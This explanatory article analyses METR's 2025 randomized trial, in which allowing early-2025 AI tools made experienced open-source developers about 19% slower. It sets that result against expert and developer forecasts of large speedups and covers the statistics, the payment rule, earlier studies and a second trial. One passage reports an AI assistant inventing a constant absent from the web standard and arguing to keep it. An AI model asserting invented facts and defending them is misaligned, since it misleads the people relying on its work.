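# Expert forecasts of AI coding speedup and METR's measured slowdown

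## What did METR's trial measure, and how firm is the slowdown?

METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research, is an independent non-profit that studies what AI systems can do. In the first half of 2025, it ran a randomized trial to measure how AI tools affect the time experienced programmers take to complete tasks, using chance to decide which tasks allowed AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had forecast that AI would save time, and so, on average, had the 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts whose predictions METR collected during the trial. How wrong those forecasts were depends on what the 19% figure measures and how reliable it is.

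### The design

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe the trial in full in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The sixteen participants were regular contributors to large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to). They had worked on their own project for five years on average. On average, the projects had 1.1 million lines of code and were about ten years old. Their maintainers are strict about which changes they accept. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

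Each developer listed issues, which are defined pieces of work on a software project, such as a bug to fix or a feature to add. The developers wanted to do this work anyway, though METR asked them to split anything large into pieces of two hours or less. They forecast how long each issue would take with AI and without it. After these forecasts, METR flipped a simulated coin for each issue, rather than each developer, to decide whether the issue was AI-allowed or AI-disallowed.

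In one issue, a sentence-splitting function in the JavaScript library stdlib wrongly returned a separate sentence for every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!". The developer forecast that the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The issue was randomly assigned to be fixed without AI, and the developer finished in 24 minutes.

The order of these steps matters. Several earlier field studies counted output, such as lines of code or the number of submitted changes, which AI can inflate without any more work getting done. Writing down the issue first leaves much less room for this, though a developer might still do a fuller job when AI is available. METR's evidence on whether this happened is mixed.

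Developers could use any AI tool or none on AI-allowed issues, so strictly speaking the trial measures the effect of being allowed to use AI. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On AI-disallowed issues, developers could not use generative AI. They worked through their lists in any order, usually recorded their screens, and reported how much active time each issue took, including any changes after a colleague's review. They completed 246 issues, 136 AI-allowed and 110 AI-disallowed, which took two hours each on average.

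### Two scales that are easy to confuse

METR reports its result as a change in completion time: the percentage by which tasks take more (+) or less (−) time when developers may use AI. The other common scale is the speedup factor, which is the time without AI divided by the time with AI allowed. A factor of 2 means half the time, 1 means no difference and 0.5 means twice the time. The conversion is

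speedup factor = 1 / (1 + change in completion time)

so 19% more time is a factor of 1/1.19, or 0.84. A slowdown is a positive change in completion time, or equivalently a factor below 1.

In a story about this trial, a "39% speedup" means 39% less time, not 39% faster work. Someone who needs 39% less time works at 1.64 times the old pace, which is 64% faster. Press accounts confuse the two measures. The loose usage begins with Becker and colleagues, who call a reduction in time a "speedup" and admit in a footnote that this is a mild abuse of language. In the blurb for a podcast episode, Complex Systems' *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, the forecasts became "24-40% speed improvements". Newman (2025), in *Not So Fast*, an otherwise careful walk through the trial, wrote of a 19 percent decrease in productivity, but taking 19% more time means producing 16% less per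 hour. The resulting error is three percentage points in Newman's case, but 25 at the size of the experts' forecasts.

### From raw times to +19%

AI-allowed issues took 34% longer on average than AI-disallowed ones, a larger slowdown than the headline estimate. Part of this raw difference reflects difficulty rather than AI, because random assignment happened to put slightly harder issues in the AI-allowed condition. Developers had forecast that those issues would take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the others, a gap that could easily arise by chance.

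METR corrected for this with a log-linear regression:

log Tᵢ = α + β·AIᵢ + δ·log Fᵢ + εᵢ

Here Tᵢ is the time issue i took, Fᵢ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, AIᵢ is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 otherwise, and εᵢ is the unexplained remainder. The regression uses the forecast to predict how long the issue should take, then estimates the further multiple associated with allowing AI. Adding β to the logarithm of a time multiplies the time by e^β, so the fractional change in completion time is e^β − 1. The forecasts suit this purpose because developers made them before the coin flip and because they had a correlation of about 0.6 with actual times.

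The estimate of β is about 0.17, which corresponds to a 19% slowdown, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. If the study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true effect.

METR later released its data issue by issue, and Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reproduced the estimate exactly. The reanalysis also shows that METR's explanation of the gap between 34% and 19% is incomplete. Correcting for the harder issues lowers the 34% only to 24%. The rest of the drop comes from running the regression on log times, which averages proportional changes and so counts short and long issues equally, whereas a ratio of average times gives long issues more weight. The two measures would agree if the unexplained variation were the same in both conditions, as METR assumed. But times varied somewhat more when AI was allowed, which meant more very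 long issues and a higher average.

| What the number averages | Adjusted for forecast length | Unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional change per issue | +18.8% (−0.2 to +41.6) | +23.0% (+0.8 to +50.0) |
| Change in total hours | +24.0% (+0.4 to +53.2) | +33.7% (+8.7 to +64.4) |

The brackets show Lijo's 95% intervals, from a method meant for studies with few participants. METR defined its effect as a ratio of average times and asked its expert forecasters to predict that ratio, so there is at least as good a case for comparing the forecasts with +24% as with +19%, the usual figure and the smallest of the four.

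### How much the number can bear

The trial does not firmly rule out zero slowdown. The lower end of METR's interval is just above zero, and the interval from Lijo's small-sample version of the same estimate just includes zero. With this much noise, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% slowdown as reliably would have required about 1,350 issues and proportionally more developers.

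The noise is plausible because some tasks took far more or less time than forecast. One participant expected a performance fix with AI allowed to take half an hour and spent more than four hours on it. The same person forecast twenty minutes for a bug fix without AI and finished it in six.

The trial is stronger evidence against the forecasts than it is for a slowdown. On the log scale, METR's estimate is about two standard errors from no effect and about eight from the 38% reduction in time that machine learning experts predicted on average. In an essay on how it presented the finding, METR (2025) regarded "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" as a more statistically robust takeaway than the slowdown. It still put the slowdown in the headline because it was confident that it had measured a real effect among the developers in the trial.

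That confidence rests on a series of checks. Developers reported their own times, so METR used the length of their screen recordings instead where it could. This gave a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from self-reports on the same issues. When the study ended, 27 issues had not gone through review, and METR had filled in their post-review times with the average for their condition. As an extreme test, it instead assumed an hour for the missing issues in one condition and no time for those in the other. The slowdown was 14% or 23%, depending on which condition got the hour.

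Some developers switched to Cursor for AI-allowed work from an editor they knew better, which could have slowed them for reasons unrelated to AI. Among those who used comparable editors in both conditions, the slowdown was 24%. Developers also left 13 of their assigned issues unfinished, and the comparison would be unfair if they had skipped the hard ones when working without AI. Among developers who finished all their issues, the slowdown was 21%. All these checks use the same pool of issues, so they can rule out specific sources of bias but cannot reduce the sampling error.

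Compliance was imperfect. METR's reviewers saw AI in use in 3 of 54 recordings of AI-disallowed work and no AI use in about a sixth of the AI-allowed recordings they labelled. Both lapses make the two conditions more alike, so they should pull the estimate towards zero rather than create a slowdown.

METR also could not hide from developers whether AI was allowed on an issue. Developers might have worked harder on the issues where it was not allowed, to outdo the AI. Newman pointed out that this extra effort should have faded over the fifteen or so issues each developer completed, but that the slowdown did not fade.

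Recht (2025) raised a harder objection, doubting that the error bars mean much. METR's developers chose the order of their work after they knew which issues were AI-allowed, and one task can affect the next because people tire and get better with a new tool. If developers saved AI-disallowed issues for when they felt fresh, the AI-allowed ones would look slow whatever effect the tools had. Becker and colleagues concede the point. No developer reported working this way, but METR did not see their whole working days and cannot rule it out.

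Recht also objected that the regression assumes one common effect for everybody. This objection is less serious, because random assignment still lets METR estimate an average when effects differ. They evidently do differ, since METR's separate estimates for each developer show a slowdown for three quarters of them. The trial cannot show the effect on any single issue, because nobody did the same issue both with and without AI. Lijo calculated that the data are compatible with AI having helped on as few as 3% of the issues or as many as 82%.

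### Beyond these developers and these tools

Sixteen people working on mature code they know very well are a narrow base, and METR lists several things its evidence does not show. METR does not claim that these developers or projects are typical, so the result does not show that AI fails to speed up most software developers. The evidence also does not cover work outside software. Even in this setting, the same models might have saved time with better prompting or training on a particular project, or for people with far more practice at using AI. Some of the sixteen may have worked faster with AI during the trial itself. The evidence also does not show that later AI systems would fail to help in exactly this setting.

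In a 2026 reanalysis, an analyst tried to estimate how much the result of another trial might differ from this one. The model adds together an average effect across settings, a deviation specific to this study, and sampling error. A single trial can't show how large such deviations usually are, so the analyst estimated this from collections of medical trials and economics experiments, and also tried a deliberately vague assumption. The probability that the average effect across settings is a slowdown was between 66% and 79%. The 95% range for that average runs from −55% to +193% under one of the economics-based assumptions, and from roughly −29% to +70% under the tightest medical one.

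Those ranges depend more on the borrowed variation than on METR's data, and it is far from clear that drug trials are a good guide to how much the effects of coding tools vary between workplaces. Still, people usually read +19% as the effect of AI on programmers, which assumes no variation between settings at all and is harder to defend. The reanalysis barely changes the estimate for METR's own sixteen developers, but it widens the range of results to expect elsewhere.

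The result applies to the AI tools of early 2025. Developers completed most of the issues in February and March of that year, and Newman noted that none of them had yet adopted Claude Code or Codex, which carry out longer stretches of programming on their own. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which many developers avoided because they did not want to work without AI, and judged that the tools were likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

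## What did the economists and machine learning experts predict, and how were they asked?

METR asked 88 experts for forecasts so that it could compare the trial's result with what experts already believed about AI's capabilities. It gathered the forecasts while the developers in the trial were still working through their issues. The 34 economics experts were mainly academics and PhD students at universities with leading economics graduate programmes. The 54 machine learning experts were staff at frontier AI laboratories (the companies that build the most advanced models) and academics at universities with leading computer science programmes.

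Economists study productivity and machine learning researchers know the tools, so these were sensible people to ask. But METR did not sample them at random, so the averages describe these 88 people rather than their professions as a whole.

METR told the experts that it was part-way through the study and did not yet know the final result, though accounts of the trial often say the forecasts came before it began. By then METR had recruited all sixteen developers and trained them to use Cursor. Joel Becker, the paper's first-named author, said on Complex Systems that the experts made their predictions "ahead of time", which is true only in the sense that the final result was not yet known. METR's wording leaves open whether the team had seen any interim data, but if it had, it gave the experts no hint of a slowdown.

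### What METR told the experts

METR sent the experts an information sheet, which it later printed as an appendix to the paper. The sheet explained how METR had found the developers and how the trial worked, including that developers could choose not to use AI on AI-allowed issues. It also gave background on open-source development and AI tools for experts who needed it.

A table in the sheet listed the projects with their age, popularity, number of contributors and lines of code. The named projects had between about 60,000 and 8 million lines and were between two and 21 years old. Many of the machine learning experts must have known some of them well, since the list included scikit-learn and Hugging Face's Transformers, two of the most widely used code libraries in their field. Anyone who read the table would have known that the trial was not about small, new programs.

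The sheet also covered the developers' experience with AI. According to METR's early figures, 94% had used web-based chatbots in their programming work, 56% had used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and 25% had used Cursor. The final count for Cursor was 44%, or seven of the sixteen developers rather than four.

This mistake should have made the experts more cautious, if it affected them at all, because people tend to be slower with a tool they have never used. Someone who had advised METR on the paper's statistics pointed this out in a comment on *On METR's AI Coding RCT*, a blog post about the trial. The forecasters believed that three quarters of the developers were new to Cursor and still predicted a substantial speedup. If Cursor takes a long time to learn, the experts did not expect that to matter much. Nate Rush, who ran the trial with Becker and colleagues, made a similar point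 when a blogger suggested that inexperience explained the slowdown.

Two other details could have mattered more. METR told the experts that the developers were experienced contributors, but not that they had worked on their own projects for five years on average. An AI tool has less to add when developers know a project that well. The experts may also have pictured longer tasks than the developers worked on. According to the sheet, developers were to split issues likely to take more than four hours into pieces of at least two hours, but in the paper two hours is the maximum. It is hard to tell whether this would have raised or lowered the forecasts.

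### The forecasts

METR asked for a speedup factor, gave 2, 1 and 0.5 as examples, and later converted the answers into changes in completion time. The table shows the published figures and the equivalent factors.

| | Economics (34 experts) | As a factor | Machine learning (54 experts) | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most optimistic | −80.0% | 5.00 | −88.9% | 9.00 |
| 25th percentile | −56.0% | 2.27 | −55.5% | 2.25 |
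| Median | −37.5% | 1.60 | −33.3% | 1.50 |
| 75th percentile | −26.3% | 1.36 | −20.2% | 1.25 |
| Least optimistic | +81.8% | 0.55 | 0.0% | 1.00 |
| Mean | −38.7% | | −38.0% | |

Forecasts varied widely within each group, although the two means are less than a percentage point apart. The middle half of the economists' forecasts spans 30 percentage points, and the middle half of the machine learning experts' spans 35. The most optimistic machine learning expert predicted a ninefold speedup, which would cut a two-hour issue to 13 minutes. The median forecast, a speedup of 1.5 times, would cut it to 80 minutes. The slowdown METR measured would lengthen it to about 143 minutes.

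No machine learning expert forecast a slowdown. The most pessimistic forecast was that AI would make no difference, and at least three quarters of the experts expected it to save a fifth of the time or more.

At least one economist gave a factor below 1. That forecast, 0.55, means that work would take 82% more time with AI, a far bigger slowdown than METR found. Becker and colleagues do not say whether the economist expected this. The economist may have inverted the ratio, meaning that work with AI would take 55% of the usual time. Or the economist may have confused two scales. METR's examples gave percentages alongside the factors, with a factor of 2 as a "100% speedup", and METR had to remind the experts to answer with the factor. Someone who meant a 55% speedup should have written 1.55 but may have written 0.55.

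This one answer is part of the reason the two groups' means are nearly identical. The economists' mean would be about 42% less time if the answer were left out, or if the economist had meant either of the alternatives. The means would then differ by four points, which is still small next to the disagreement within each group.

### Averages depend on the scale

The published means are averages of the forecasts after each was converted from a speedup factor to a percentage change in time. Averaging the factors first would have given a different answer. For example, the economists' two extreme forecasts were factors of 5 and 0.55, which convert to 80% less time and 82% more. Those changes average about +1%, whereas the factors average 2.78, which converts to 64% less time.

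The two averages differ because time savings can't exceed 100%, however large the speedup factor, while there is no limit to how much longer a task can take. An extreme slowdown therefore has a large effect on an average of time changes, while an extreme speedup has a large effect on an average of factors. Whenever forecasts differ, averaging the factors first gives a larger saving, so METR's choice to average time changes made the experts look somewhat less optimistic. The medians avoid this problem because the same forecast is in the middle on either scale.

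The same thing can happen within one expert's forecast, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Suppose an expert thinks speedup factors of 1 and 3 are equally likely, and reports the average, 2. METR would convert this to 50% less time. But a factor of 1 means no change and a factor of 3 means 67% less time, which average out at 33% less. Some of the savings that METR attributed to the experts may be too large for this reason.

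It is unlikely to explain the miss, though. An expert who forecast a speedup factor of 1.5 could have expected a slowdown only if they were extremely unsure. They might, for example, have given even odds to 0.5 and 2.5, which would mean they saw a 50% chance that AI doubles the time a task takes.

It is also somewhat unclear which result the forecasts should be compared with. Read literally, the question on METR's sheet refers to the raw ratio of average times, which was about 0.75 (34% more time) rather than 0.84. On that reading, the economists' average error rises from 58 to 73 percentage points.

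The literal reading is a little unfair to the experts, since they could not have known that the AI-allowed condition would get harder issues by chance. Becker and colleagues describe the target in the paper as their own point estimate, which supports the usual comparison with 19%. The forecasts miss in the same direction under either reading, though by different amounts.

### What the payment rewarded

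To encourage accuracy, METR offered each expert a payment that shrank with the square of the error:

payment = max(0, $50 × (1 − (true factor − forecast factor)²))

For about a third of the experts the maximum was $100 instead of $50. With a true factor of 0.84 and the $50 maximum, the formula gives these payments:

| Forecast factor | Error | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 (the lowest forecast) | 0.29 | about $46 |
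| 1.00 (no difference) | 0.16 | about $49 |
| 1.50 (machine learning median) | 0.66 | about $28 |
| 1.60 (economics median) | 0.76 | about $21 |
| 1.84 or more | 1.00 or more | nothing |

At least a quarter of each group forecast a factor above 2.2 and so would have earned nothing. The economist who answered 0.55, possibly by mistake, would have done better than almost everyone else. If METR had used the raw ratio instead, the two median forecasts would have earned about $22 and $14.

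Becker and colleagues point out that their rule is not "proper". A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. Without the floor at zero, experts could expect to earn the most by reporting the average of the factors they thought possible, weighted by probability. With the floor, this is no longer guaranteed, because the payment stops falling once a forecast is off by 1.

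Suppose an expert sees a 60% chance that the true factor is 1.2 and a 40% chance that it is 3. The weighted average is 1.92. Reporting it would earn about $24 if the truth is 1.2 and nothing if the truth is 3, for an expected payment of about $14. Reporting 1.2 would earn the full $50 with a probability of 60%, for an expected $30. The expert therefore earns more on average by reporting the likelier factor. Without the $0 floor, reporting 1.2 would cost the expert $112 if the truth were 3, and reporting the weighted average would have the higher expected payment.

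METR chose the rule because it was simple and clear, and probably few experts did this arithmetic for $50. Any who did would probably have lowered their forecasts. Factors can't fall below zero but can be very large, so an unsure expert's average is likely to be higher than the outcome they think most probable. If so, the flaw in the payment rule reduced the forecasting error.

The formula also penalizes equal errors in the speedup factor equally, even when they represent very different amounts of time. A forecast of 2 when the true factor is 1 gets the same penalty as a forecast of 9 when the true factor is 8. The first forecast is off by half the original time, and the second by little more than 1% of it.

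### One number from each expert

METR asked for point forecasts, meaning a single number with no statement of how sure the expert was. An answer of 1.5 could come from someone confident that the factor lay between 1.4 and 1.6, or from someone who saw a one-in-five chance that AI would slow the developers down. Their entries in METR's data would be identical, although the measured slowdown should have surprised the first person far more than the second.

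For the same reason, the fact that none of the machine learning experts forecast a slowdown does not mean they all ruled one out. The spread of answers within a group also does not show how unsure its members were, because they could all be unsure and still give similar answers. METR could have asked every expert for the probability of a factor below 1, which would have shown how many of them took a slowdown seriously.

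The paper records the experts' numbers but not their reasoning. The nearest substitute is Becker's recollection on Complex Systems that he had "similar expectations to these experts" and thought AI tools would bring a significant speedup even in large, complex projects. Becker helped run the trial and could find out far more about the developers than METR put in the information sheet. He is only one person, but his case suggests that a fuller sheet would not have changed the forecasts much.

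Becker recalled that when the data started to come in, the team thought it couldn't be true. The developers were free not to use the AI tools, so the worst result should have been no speedup. The researchers watched many hours of screen recordings, looking for problems with the experiment, and found the developers doing mostly reasonable things. The machine learning experts also knew that the developers could choose not to use AI, which may be why their lowest forecast was exactly 1, meaning no speedup.

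## Why did developers and experts both expect AI to save time?

The experts didn't know the developers and had only an information sheet about their work. The sixteen developers knew their code, listed their own issues and would do the work themselves. They also expected AI to save time, but less than the experts did.

### What the developers expected

Before randomly assigning each issue, Becker and colleagues collected forecasts of how long it would take without AI and with the developer using AI tools to the best of their ability.

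| Condition after the coin flip | Issues | Mean forecast with AI | Mean forecast without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-allowed | 136 | 87 minutes | 116 minutes |
| AI-disallowed | 110 | 82 minutes | 106 minutes |

Across all 246 issues, the forecasts average 84.8 minutes with AI and 111.5 without. The ratio is 0.76, or 24% less time.

After the trial, an exit survey asked each developer for a single speedup factor covering all their issues. METR gave more weight to developers who had completed more issues, and the average post hoc estimate came to 20% less time. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the averages compare as follows:

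| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' post hoc estimate | 80 |
| METR's measurement | 119 |

After doing the work, the developers gave an estimate only four minutes closer to the measured result, still 39 minutes short of it. Their records were unusually good. Becker pointed out on Complex Systems that they had written down their forecasts, their actual times and notes on where AI had helped. But no record could show how long an AI-allowed issue would have taken without AI. A slowdown of a fifth is easy to miss when individual issues overrun their forecasts by far more.

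AI may also have made the work feel easier. One developer told METR that issues felt like less effort when AI was allowed, although another noticed no difference, and 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial. METR could not tell whether they were accepting slower work because it took less effort. If they were, some may have thought they were working faster because the work felt easier.

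The developers' forecasts were partly right. They correlated with actual times at 0.64 on AI-allowed issues and 0.59 on AI-disallowed ones, so developers could tell long issues from short ones about equally well in both conditions. Developers also had some idea of where AI would help. When METR split the issues into three groups by forecast saving, the slowdown shrank as the forecast saving rose. It disappeared in the group where developers had forecast saving at least a third of the time, but even there they were too optimistic, because they saved roughly none.

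Comparing the developers' accuracy with the experts' is not entirely fair. Each developer judged about fifteen issues one by one, and errors on single issues partly cancel out in an average. Each expert made one estimate of the average for people they had never met. The developers also answered a slightly different question, because they forecast their time *using* AI, while the trial allowed AI but didn't require it. Skipping AI on some issues should shrink the measured effect, but it can't turn a saving into a slowdown.

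With all these advantages, the developers should have forecast better than the experts, and they did, but by surprisingly little. Their forecast was only about a quarter of the way from the machine learning experts' 62 minutes to the measured 119.

### Earlier studies had found large savings

Published research gave people good reason to expect a speedup. The best-known result came from a 2022 experiment with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) recruited 95 freelancers for *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* and asked them to write a toy HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages. The work was done when it passed twelve automated tests, which the freelancers could see. Among those who finished, programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, so the Copilot group took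 56% less time (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). Three of the four researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

Later results were mostly smaller. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, treats GitHub's figure as the main early reference point and notes that studies extending the work to broader populations all found smaller gains. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer. Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

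In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers the same task in code they had not seen before. Those with AI took an estimated 21% less time after adjustment for differences between the engineers, but the interval around that estimate ran from 40% less to 3% more.

Becker and colleagues list three more studies:

- Weber, Brandmaier and colleagues (2024), in *Significant Productivity Gains through Programming with Large Language Models*, gave set Python tasks to 24 programmers, who met the requirements at a 65% higher rate with AI.
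- Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and labour productivity*, found 55% more code output at the Chinese company Ant Group, although the gain was statistically significant only for junior staff.
- A natural experiment with Copilot found 37% more commits (saved changes to code) in open-source projects.

We can put these results on one scale by assuming that someone who produces 26% more work in the same hours spends 21% less time on each piece (1/1.26 ≈ 0.79).

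| Study | What it measured | Rough change in completion time |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Time on a set task | −56% |
| Weber and colleagues | Requirements met on set tasks | −39% |
| Gambacorta and colleagues | Lines of code | −35% |
| Copilot natural experiment | Commits | −27% |
| Cui and colleagues | Pull requests | −21% |
| Paradis and colleagues | Time on a set task | −21% |

The simple average of the six results is a 33% time saving, equal to the machine learning experts' median forecast and slightly below the economists' 37.5%. This fits the idea that the experts stayed close to numbers they had already seen in the literature. But METR did not publish the experts' reasons, so nobody has tested this, and six results this different could average 33% by chance. At least some researchers did reason this way, since Paradis and colleagues wrote before presenting their results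 that they expected a time saving in line with the findings of Peng and Cui.

None of the six studies closely matched METR's trial. Three used artificial tasks, such as a toy web server, which probably resembles many programs in an AI model's training data. The other three counted output, which AI can inflate. Peng, Cui and Gambacorta all found larger gains for less experienced people, which was a reason to forecast a smaller speedup for experienced developers. Paradis and colleagues saw hints of the opposite, but these were not statistically significant.

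Experts also had a reason to forecast a larger speedup. Five of the studies used AI models weaker than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and Paradis and colleagues did not report which model they used. METR's developers had much newer models. An expert who relied only on Cui and Paradis would have forecast about 21%, close to the developers' own forecast. An expert had to put a lot of weight on the earlier, larger results or on AI progress since then to reach 38% or 39%.

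Peng's experiment may also help explain why METR's developers' estimates improved so little after they had done the work. Freelancers who had used Copilot estimated that it made them 35% more productive. Those without it watched a one-minute video and estimated, on average, that it would have given them the same gain. Both groups guessed too low. Perhaps people base such estimates on a general impression of the tool, which can be wrong in either direction, rather than on how their own work went.

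### Benchmark scores were impressive

AI models were also doing well on benchmarks, which are standard sets of automatically graded problems. SWE-bench, one of the best known, uses real issues from open-source projects and tests whether the model's code works. A high score on it seems like direct evidence that AI can do the work in METR's trial.

Becker warned on Complex Systems that a project might not accept code that passes such tests. METR had preliminary evidence of this from several of the trial's projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working without human help, could often implement the core of an issue, but it typically left out important documentation, broke style rules or omitted key tests. A developer who has worked on a project for five years may spend less time on the core than on these other requirements.

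Machine learning experts presumably follow benchmarks more closely than economists do, but they did not forecast larger savings. This may mean that benchmarks were not the main source of optimism, and that both groups relied on something they shared, such as the productivity studies or their own use of chatbots. Possibly, though, the economists relied on the studies and the machine learning experts on the benchmarks, and they arrived at similar forecasts.

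### The setting favoured the developers over the AI

METR examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown. It judged five likely to have contributed and six unlikely, and found the evidence on the other ten unclear. The forecasters would have had to take such factors into account to predict the slowdown, but the factors do not explain why they expected AI to save time.

One of the five factors is over-optimism about AI. Developers were free to stop using AI whenever it slowed them down, but METR argues that they kept using it because they believed it was helping. It cites their forecasts and post hoc estimates as evidence. If METR is right, the mistaken expectation contributed to the slowdown.

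Familiarity with the code is another factor. For the second half of the issues, developers rated in advance how much experience they had with that type of task and how much they would need to look things up. The slowdown was larger on issues where they had more experience and on those where they needed to look up less. Their comments fit this pattern. A developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code changes) thought AI had saved three hours. Another said AI had no chance of beating the dedicated maintainer of a very specialized part of the code.

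METR relied on developers' reports and the contrast with the small tasks in earlier studies to assess the effect of the projects' size and complexity. One developer said the AI failed to make an edit properly and then changed unrelated parts of the file, apparently because the file was so large.

The evidence that the AI was unreliable is more concrete. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the code suggestions that Cursor generated. All of them reported having to modify AI-written code, and 56% often had to make major changes. Three quarters said they read every line. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI, then threw the changes away and did the work by hand.

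The last of the five is knowledge that nobody has written down. Developers told METR that the AI behaved like a newcomer to the project. It might not have been told, for instance, that an odd-looking line has to stay because older data depends on it. METR's only evidence for this is what the developers reported, but it would help explain why so many suggestions needed fixing.

Screen recordings show that when AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They instead wrote prompts, waited for the AI and reviewed its output, and they were idle somewhat more. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time and waiting about 4%, which would be 11 and 5 minutes of a 119-minute issue. METR labelled the shorter recordings first, so these shares may differ for long issues.

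One participant's experience shows how these problems combine. This developer has maintained jsdom, a JavaScript implementation of most of a web browser's engine, since 2012. In one task where AI was allowed, the developer expected to write a large number of tests in an hour, but it took four hours and twenty minutes. The AI had plenty of examples in neighbouring folders but did not follow their conventions, such as linking each test to the bug it covered. The developer kept checking the output and refining the prompt until the AI produced three or four good tests in a row. Then it would go wrong again, and the developer had to restart the session.

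On another task, the AI invented a constant that was not in the official web standard and argued for keeping it. The developer found repetitive work more engaging with AI, like a game of getting the AI to do everything, but did not think AI made it faster. People tend to remember a run of good tests when they estimate how much AI helps, though nobody knows how long the same tests would have taken by hand.

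METR's evidence for the five factors is suggestive at best. Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably, and anyone who checks this many factors will find some patterns by chance. METR randomized only whether AI was allowed, so familiar issues may differ from unfamiliar ones in other ways that affect how useful AI is.

The experts knew the size and age of the projects, but not how often developers rejected the AI's suggestions or how long they spent checking them. The developers could better anticipate these problems, at least on their own projects, but still expected AI to save time.

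### Was inexperience with Cursor to blame?

Critics of the trial offered the simpler explanation that most of the developers were still learning Cursor. Nearly all had used chatbots, but directing an AI that edits files across a project may be a separate skill. If so, the experts may have been right about developers who have practised it.

Inexperience with Cursor can't fully explain why the experts' forecasts were wrong, because their information sheet understated how many developers had used it. Some evidence also suggests that inexperience doesn't explain the slowdown. Developers who had used Cursor before the trial were slowed down about as much as those who had not. Leaving out each developer's first eight AI-allowed issues made little difference, and the slowdown did not clearly shrink over the first 50 hours of use. The jsdom maintainer, who had little experience with such tools, also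 doubted that inexperience mattered much and thought METR's short training was enough.

The estimated effect of AI is roughly zero for the two developers in METR's trial who had more than 50 hours of Cursor experience. METR originally counted only one, who took about 25% less time when AI was allowed, and critics could cite that result in their favour. After METR put the paper online, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, reported having made a mistake in the survey and having had more than 100 hours of experience before the trial. METR corrected this in a footnote but left the original chart unchanged, so people who look only at the chart still see a large speedup.

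An average of zero for two people is very weak evidence about what longer practice can do. METR's data are evidence against gains in the first 50 hours, but a skill that takes hundreds of hours to learn would hardly show up in them. Even a clear speedup among heavy users would be hard to interpret, because people who rely on AI may get slower at working without it.

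## What does the miss say about expert judgement of AI's effects?

Becker and colleagues concluded that researchers need field experiments with robust outcome measures, and should not rely solely on expert forecasts or developer surveys. A field experiment takes place during people's ordinary work, and a robust measure is one that AI can't raise unless more work gets done.

METR has a similar worry about AI companies, some of which ask their staff how much AI speeds up AI development. According to METR, Anthropic surveyed fewer than 20 people for its reports on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and 130 for its report on Claude Mythos. If those employees misjudge AI's effect as badly as the developers in METR's study did, a company could report a speedup when there was none.

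### The second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 issues from 143 projects. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a more varied set of projects, some of them smaller and newer. Developers again described each issue before METR randomly assigned it. METR paid them $50 an hour instead of the earlier $150.

| Developers | Change in completion time | Confidence interval |
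|---|---|---|
| First trial, all sixteen | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, ten returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero. METR also thinks the new figures probably understate how much time AI saves, because of a selection effect. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the issues that enter a trial but can't correct for the issues and developers that stay out.

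Suppose a developer has ten issues that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI makes no difference to eight of them and cuts the other two to 20 minutes each. The total falls from 1,000 to 840 minutes, a saving of 16%. If the developer keeps those two issues out of the trial because they might have to do them without AI, the trial will show no saving.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR they had withheld some tasks for this reason. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. Other developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. These developers presumably expected the most from it. The lower pay probably made refusals more common.

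Even among issues that entered the trial, some developers were less likely to finish the AI-disallowed ones, and one developer finished none of those. If they gave up on the longest of these issues, work without AI would look faster than it was. Developers who used AI agents also had trouble reporting their time, because they often did something else while the agent worked.

METR's argument assumes that developers know roughly where AI helps them. Developers in the first trial had some idea of which issues suited AI, even though they were wrong about its average effect. That is enough to make an underestimate of the speedup likely, but not to show how large the underestimate is. METR thinks the bias is limited because selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks. It regards the data as very weak evidence of how much the effect of AI has grown.

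A speedup in late 2025 would not make the experts' forecasts right, because METR had asked them about the tools of early 2025, and many developers had since moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. An expert who predicted 38% less time may have been right that the tools would come to save time, but overestimated what they could do in early 2025. Even the 18% reduction in time for returning developers is less than half of what the experts predicted.

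There is little evidence on whether forecasters adjusted after the first result. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, hosted a question about the second trial, *How much will using AI add to (or subtract from) the time* (2025), but it had only one forecaster in its first days.

### More code does not mean as much more software

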